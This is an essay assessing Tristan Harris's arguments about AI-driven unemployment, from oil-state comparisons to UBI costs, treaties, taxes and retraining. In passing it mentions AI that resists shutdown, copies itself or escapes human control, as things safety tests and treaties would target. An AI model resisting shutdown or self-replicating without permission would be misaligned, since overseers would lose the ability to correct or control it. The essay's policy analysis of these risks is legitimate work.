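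Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion.

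Oman's people became much healthier without gaining much say in how the country was run. A government can take away people's political power and keep paying for their schools and hospitals, though Harris tends to treat the two losses as the same thing. People might be comfortable under such a government for a long time, with no way to object if it decided to stop paying.

Norway kept its democracy and its public services. It also has a national fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and that few countries are like that. They cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

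I think that finding counts against Harris more than for him, at least in the rich democracies he is mostly talking about. The United States is a much older democracy than Norway was when it struck oil, although its politics are more polarized and its companies spend far more on elections. But Norway is a poor basis for reassurance because most Norwegians still work. Oil pays for about 30 percent of the budget and taxpayers cover much of the rest, so its example doesn't show what happens to a democracy that hardly needs its workers.

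Oil companies can also sell to foreigners, whereas AI companies need customers in an economy where many people have lost their wages. Williamson asked Harris where the money would come from, and Harris said he didn't know and didn't think anyone did. Drago and Laine suggest that companies, states and very rich people could trade among themselves for land, energy, weapons or trips to Mars. Until such an economy exists, businesses need ordinary people as customers, which gives them some leverage even if they have no work to withhold.

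### Whether job loss would mobilize people

Harris says people without jobs will be powerless, but he also expects them to start revolutions. He said on Making Sense that the United States and China are heading for "mutually assured political revolution", and that 20 percent unemployment for three years was enough to bring fascism to Germany. On other shows he said the same unemployment rate led to the French Revolution.

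The German number is about right, since unemployment in Germany rose from around 15 percent in 1930 to 30 percent in 1932. But Gary King and colleagues found in 2008 that unemployed Germans tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis gained more from shopkeepers, small farmers and others who were struggling but still had work. Nobody measured unemployment in France in 1789, and historians usually point to the price of bread and the bankruptcy of the state as causes of the revolution.

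If mass unemployment can bring down governments, then governments have a strong reason to prevent it or to look after the people it hurts. Workers might therefore have more political leverage in the early years of displacement than they have now. Harris partly agrees. He told Bartlett that politicians gain nothing by talking about AI now, but that those who try to limit job losses will have an opportunity once the losses begin.

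Unemployment doesn't always make people more political, though. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers who went to live there expected anger but mostly found apathy. People borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had far more time to read, and political clubs lost members. More recent American research shows that people who lose their jobs are less likely to vote, but Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found in 2014 that turnout rises where unemployment goes up, perhaps because the job losses worry people who are still working.

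Drago and Laine give three reasons to doubt that the threat of revolt will protect people. The state would still have no economic reason to invest in them. A government that gave in to protesters could break its promises once they had gone home. And AI could help governments find dissidents before they organize, while cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

The last of these is the most worrying, because rulers have always needed other people to put down a revolt. In February 1917, the Tsar lost control of Petrograd when soldiers refused to keep shooting at the crowds and joined them. A government that policed with machines wouldn't run that risk. But this means workers wouldn't lose their last chance to be heard until AI can replace soldiers and police, which could be well after it replaces paralegals and programmers.

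## What Harris proposes and whether it would protect workers

Harris wants people to use their political power while they still have it, and he gave Bartlett a long list of things to demand. Most aim to keep AI under human control. Few mention jobs, so it is not obvious how they would help a paralegal or a programmer.

### Narrow AI

On The Diary Of A CEO, Harris proposed that companies stop racing to AGI and instead make narrow AI for purposes such as tutoring, farming and manufacturing. Of his proposals, this one most directly addresses job loss. He said it would strengthen the economy without replacing jobs faster than people can retrain. He believes China is already doing something similar, and cited a New York Times article by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu about the country's focus on practical uses of AI.

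Narrow AI could still displace many people, even if a displaced bookkeeper could move to work that the bookkeeping software can't do. An AI that only answers customer calls would be enough to cause the damage Harris fears in the Philippines. China is also an awkward example, because narrow robots can replace factory workers and its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined.

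It matters more whether a tool makes people's work more valuable. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson call AI that does this "pro-worker". Such a tool might help a new electrician find a fault that only a veteran could have found before. Harris has known about the idea since at least May 2024, when his podcast with Raskin, *Your Undivided Attention*, had Acemoglu as a guest and recommended one of his papers on the subject.

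In practice, it's hard to tell which tools are pro-worker. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer service agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI that suggested replies. The agents solved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the newer and less skilled ones improved by about twice as much. The tool helped these workers, but it also means a company with the same number of calls needs about 13 percent fewer agents. Whether agents keep their jobs depends on whether cheaper service brings in more calls, which the tool's designer can't control.

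Harris also doesn't explain what would stop a company from building general AI anyway. By his own account of competition, a company that gave it up would lose to one that didn't, so this proposal depends on an agreement that binds every company.

### An agreement between the major powers

Harris wants the United States, China and other leading countries to negotiate limits on AI. He compares advanced chips to the uranium in nuclear weapons, and says governments could monitor who has the chips and what they are doing with them. One method he mentions is zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim about a data center without revealing anything else about it. He admits this would be the hardest coordination problem people have ever faced, because AI adds to a country's wealth, science and military power at once.

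An agreement could give workers more time. Suppose AI displaces 16 million Americans, about a tenth of those with jobs. American employers already lay off around 20 million people in an ordinary year. Spread over ten years, the displacement would add 8 percent to annual layoffs, but over two years it would add 40 percent, and the people affected couldn't go back to the same kind of work.

However, the limits Harris describes apply to AI that escapes human control, rather than AI that does people's jobs. On Modern Wisdom, he called for international limits on AI that copies itself or mines cryptocurrency without permission. On The Great Simplification, he wanted a treaty on AI that humanity could lose control of. An AI that drafts contracts as instructed would be legal under both. Harris also told Williamson that AI would take over all economic labor even in the best case, where it does what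 its owners want. Even a fully successful treaty against rogue AI could therefore leave workers facing the future he warns about.

To protect jobs, governments would have to limit AI that works well, and they have much less reason to agree to that. Harris's precedents include the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on blinding laser weapons. They show that rivals can cooperate to avoid a shared danger, but none of them restricted a technology because it saved labor. He also praised the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan, which survived several wars after 1960, but India had suspended it seven months before he spoke to Bartlett.

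### Rules for AI companies

Harris would make safety testing mandatory and require laboratories to tell governments and the public what they are doing. He would also make companies liable for the harm their products cause and protect whistleblowers, who now risk losing valuable stock options.

These rules could prevent a lot of harm without saving many jobs. A safety test can show whether a model resists being shut down or helps people make weapons, but a model that passes can still do a paralegal's work. Employers may be more willing to use it because it passed.

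Liability has the same gap. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a podcast episode from spring 2026, the group's policy analyst Pete Furlong said the change he would most like to see is clear accountability. He wants the law to treat AI as a product, as a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would. Product liability lets people sue over a defective product, but an AI that does a bookkeeper's job well isn't defective, so a bookkeeper who loses her job to it would have no product liability claim.

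Transparency would help workers more if it applied to employers. Harris told Hagens that chief executives were planning mass layoffs and that the only question was how long they could wait. Their employees would not learn of these plans from an AI laboratory's safety report. A bill that Hawley and Senator Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would come closer to informing them, because it would make large companies report both the layoffs and the unfilled positions that result from AI. Unfilled positions matter because the Stanford payroll data suggest that companies are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than firing existing staff.

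### Protests, boycotts and votes

Harris agreed with Bartlett that it would probably come to protests. He told listeners to vote only for politicians who make AI a "tier one issue". In spring 2026, he and his co-founder, Aza Raskin, asked their audience to press candidates in the coming midterm elections. Harris said AI wasn't among politicians' top five priorities, and he wanted people to keep calling them until it was.

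Voters can't learn much about a candidate's policies from her priorities, though. A candidate who cares only about building data centers has also made AI a tier one issue. The industry can make AI an election issue too. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the political fund Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. Workers would learn more by asking candidates what they would do about taxes, layoffs and unemployment benefits.

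The midterms alone also couldn't bring about the federal laws Harris wants. Bartlett pointed out that the AI companies have the support of President Trump, who can veto bills until January 2029. Furlong noted that states can act faster than Congress. State action works well for rules about chatbots, but a state that taxed automation heavily might drive employers to a neighboring state.

Harris also suggested boycotts to Hagens. If ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, OpenAI receives $12 billion a year from them and would lose $1.2 billion of that if a tenth left. Harris was pleased that many users had switched to Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over military contracts. Switching may reward a company for refusing to help with surveillance, but it doesn't protect an office clerk's job, because her employer can replace her with either product.

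A union contract protects particular jobs much more directly, but Harris talks about unions mainly as something factory workers had in the past. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. They won because the studios still needed them, which fits his view that workers should act early.

### Who would pay for a basic income

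Harris doubts that universal basic income (UBI) would rescue people who lose their work. He told Bartlett that the math "doesn't currently seem to work out" if everyone is to keep the life they have now. He gave no numbers, but paying $10 a day to 8 billion people would cost about $29 trillion a year, a quarter of the world's output of roughly $117 trillion in 2025. Each person would get $3,650 a year, less than a quarter of the official poverty line for an American living alone.

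This sum makes UBI look more expensive than it is, because many people would pay for their own through taxes. Someone who receives $10 and pays $10 more in tax is no worse off. The real cost is the amount transferred from richer people to poorer ones, which depends on how many people still have good incomes.

The world might also be much richer by then. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* points out that some of the gloomiest forecasts about jobs assume record economic growth. Harris has talked about growth of 15 percent a year. At that rate, the world's output would quadruple in ten years, and $29 trillion would be only 6 percent of it. If AI can take nearly everyone's job, it would probably also make the economy large enough to pay for UBI.

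Harris and Bartlett also discussed the possibility that things might cost a tenth as much to make. A family's costs would fall by less than that, because AI can't make more land in the places where people want to live. If a family spends a third of its budget on housing, and the price of everything else falls by 90 percent, its total costs fall by only 60 percent. We also can't simply add this saving to the growth, because economists already count cheaper goods as part of growth when they adjust for prices.

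Harris's better objection is about motive. He asked when a small group had ever concentrated all the wealth and then chosen to share it, and neither he nor Bartlett could think of a case. OpenAI is a partial one, because a nonprofit foundation kept about 26 percent of the company when it reorganized in October 2025. But that stake was then worth about $130 billion, enough for a single payment of $16 to each person in the world.

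Governments have forced owners to share their wealth. After the Second World War, Japan's government bought about a third of the country's farmland from landlords for very little and sold it to their tenants. Japan was under American military occupation at the time, and the landlords could not refuse. This supports Harris's view that wealth gets shared when its owners are too weak to prevent it, and it is a reason to pass the tax before the fortunes it would tax exist.

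Experiments with basic income can show how people spend the money, but they can't settle any of this, because they paid a few people in an economy where most others had jobs. In *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, Smith (2026) describes how Stockton, California, gave cash to more than 100 low-income residents for two years. Cities in 35 states copied it, and then Republicans tried to ban such programs. The attempted bans suggest that UBI would face strong opposition even while it is small.

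### The Philippines

Harris's hardest question is what happens outside the rich countries. "Are we going to have OpenAI pay for all of the Philippines?" he asked Bartlett. On Modern Wisdom, he said that customer service was 90 percent of the Philippine economy, then admitted that he didn't know the number. The true figure is far lower, since the country's whole outsourcing industry, which includes much more than call centers, earned about $38 billion in 2024, or 8 percent of the economy. The industry employed 1.8 million of the country's roughly 49 million workers.

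Losing that industry would cause a serious recession in the Philippines, but it would not destroy the economy. The Philippine government could not tax the money spent on AI instead, because when an American bank replaces its call center in Manila with an American AI, that money stays in the United States. Filipinos would then depend on the generosity of American voters, whose government closed its main foreign aid agency in July 2025. Harris is wrong about the size of the problem, but he seems right that no one has a plan to pay for it.

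### The intelligence dividend

By April 2026, Harris had proposed an alternative to relying on the owners' generosity, telling Williamson that countries should create an "intelligence dividend" by treating AI as Norway treats its oil, as something like a public utility that benefits everyone. The Center for Humane Technology likewise says AI's productivity gains "belong to all of us".

Norway's oil fund helps pay for public services instead of sending citizens checks, so Alaska is a closer model for a dividend. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents every year since 1982, including $1,000 each in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that these payments had not reduced employment overall. But the payments are too small to live on.

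A fund that replaced wages would have to be enormous. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. If the government spent 3 percent of the fund each year, roughly as Norway does, the fund would need to hold about $107 trillion. All the companies on the American stock market were together worth around $70 trillion at the end of 2025.

Harris doesn't say how the public would get its share. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and owns much of the industry. It can do this because the companies can't move the oil, whereas an AI company can build its next data center in another country. An American fund would probably have to take shares in the companies before they do most of their growing, and Harris hasn't said whether he would support that.

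### Plans that start with work

The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* (2026) deals with work more directly than Harris does in his interviews. One of its seven principles is that AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity. It says everyone should be able to find work that pays enough to live on and have some influence over technology that could change their future. It also says AI companies can put some of their gains into education and retraining. On the podcast, Furlong added apprenticeships and a tax system that favors spending on labor over replacing people. He also said people would lose meaning and purpose without work, even with a safety net, which is an objection to UBI that economic growth cannot answer.

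Good economic research supports the tax proposal. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxes labor at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at about 5 percent. They calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want to even out these rates, and they want the government to fund research on tools that complement workers.

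But a tax change saves jobs only where people and machines cost about the same. Suppose an employer pays a worker $60,000 plus $4,590 in payroll tax, and software could do her job for $62,000. Abolishing the tax would save her job. If the software costs $6,000, she loses her job with or without the tax. This reform suits the AI of the next few years better than the AGI Harris expects.

Retraining has a similar limit, since it helps only if there is other work to train for. ARI (2025), an American advocacy group, proposes vocational schooling in trades such as plumbing, along with savings accounts that carry a tax break for education. It calls these a first step and wants something on the scale of the New Deal. A tax break is not much use to someone with no income to save. Direct help can work better. Benjamin Hyman found that Americans who got retraining and benefits from a federal program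 after losing their jobs to foreign trade earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were turned down. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

Edwards told Platformer that she wants to repair the safety net, which has a gap where AI seems to be hurting people. American unemployment insurance covers people who lose a job, so a graduate who never gets a first one receives no benefits.

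Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* gives the clearest answer to what displaced workers would do. In its vision, the gains from AI would fund smaller school classes, more nurses, better care for the elderly and affordable therapy, with well-paid people doing all of this work. Hiring 5 million people at $60,000 each would cost $300 billion a year, less than a tenth of the cost of giving every American adult $1,000 a month. Many programmers would not make good nurses, and the government would still have to raise the money. But voters have long paid for teachers and nurses, and might support this more readily than paying people who don't work.

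### Who trains the beginners

Harris told Bartlett that if firms stop hiring junior lawyers, graduates can't pay off their debts, and each profession ends up with a small class of managers who have nobody to pass their knowledge on to.

This could happen even if every firm wants experienced lawyers. Say a junior costs $100,000 a year and does $100,000 worth of routine research while she learns. If AI can do the research for $5,000, the firm is now paying $95,000 to train someone who may leave for a competitor. Each firm would rather hire lawyers trained elsewhere, so none trains enough.

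Experienced people can lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22 percent afterward. Other things may have changed in those months, but the result is a reason to have people keep practicing any work they might have to take back from a machine.

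Harris's worry about a future shortage of senior lawyers doesn't fit well with his forecast of AGI within two to ten years. If AI can do all mental work by 2035, firms won't need the senior lawyers they failed to train. The shortage happens only if AI learns to do junior work but stops improving before it can do senior work, which is the outcome his critics expect.

It would also be one of the easier problems to fix. The United States already pays hospitals more than $15 billion a year through Medicare to train new doctors, because hospitals would otherwise bear the cost of training people who may later work elsewhere. The government could fund the apprenticeships Furlong mentioned in the same way, for fields such as law or programming, and it could start now, without first signing a treaty with China or settling when AGI will arrive.
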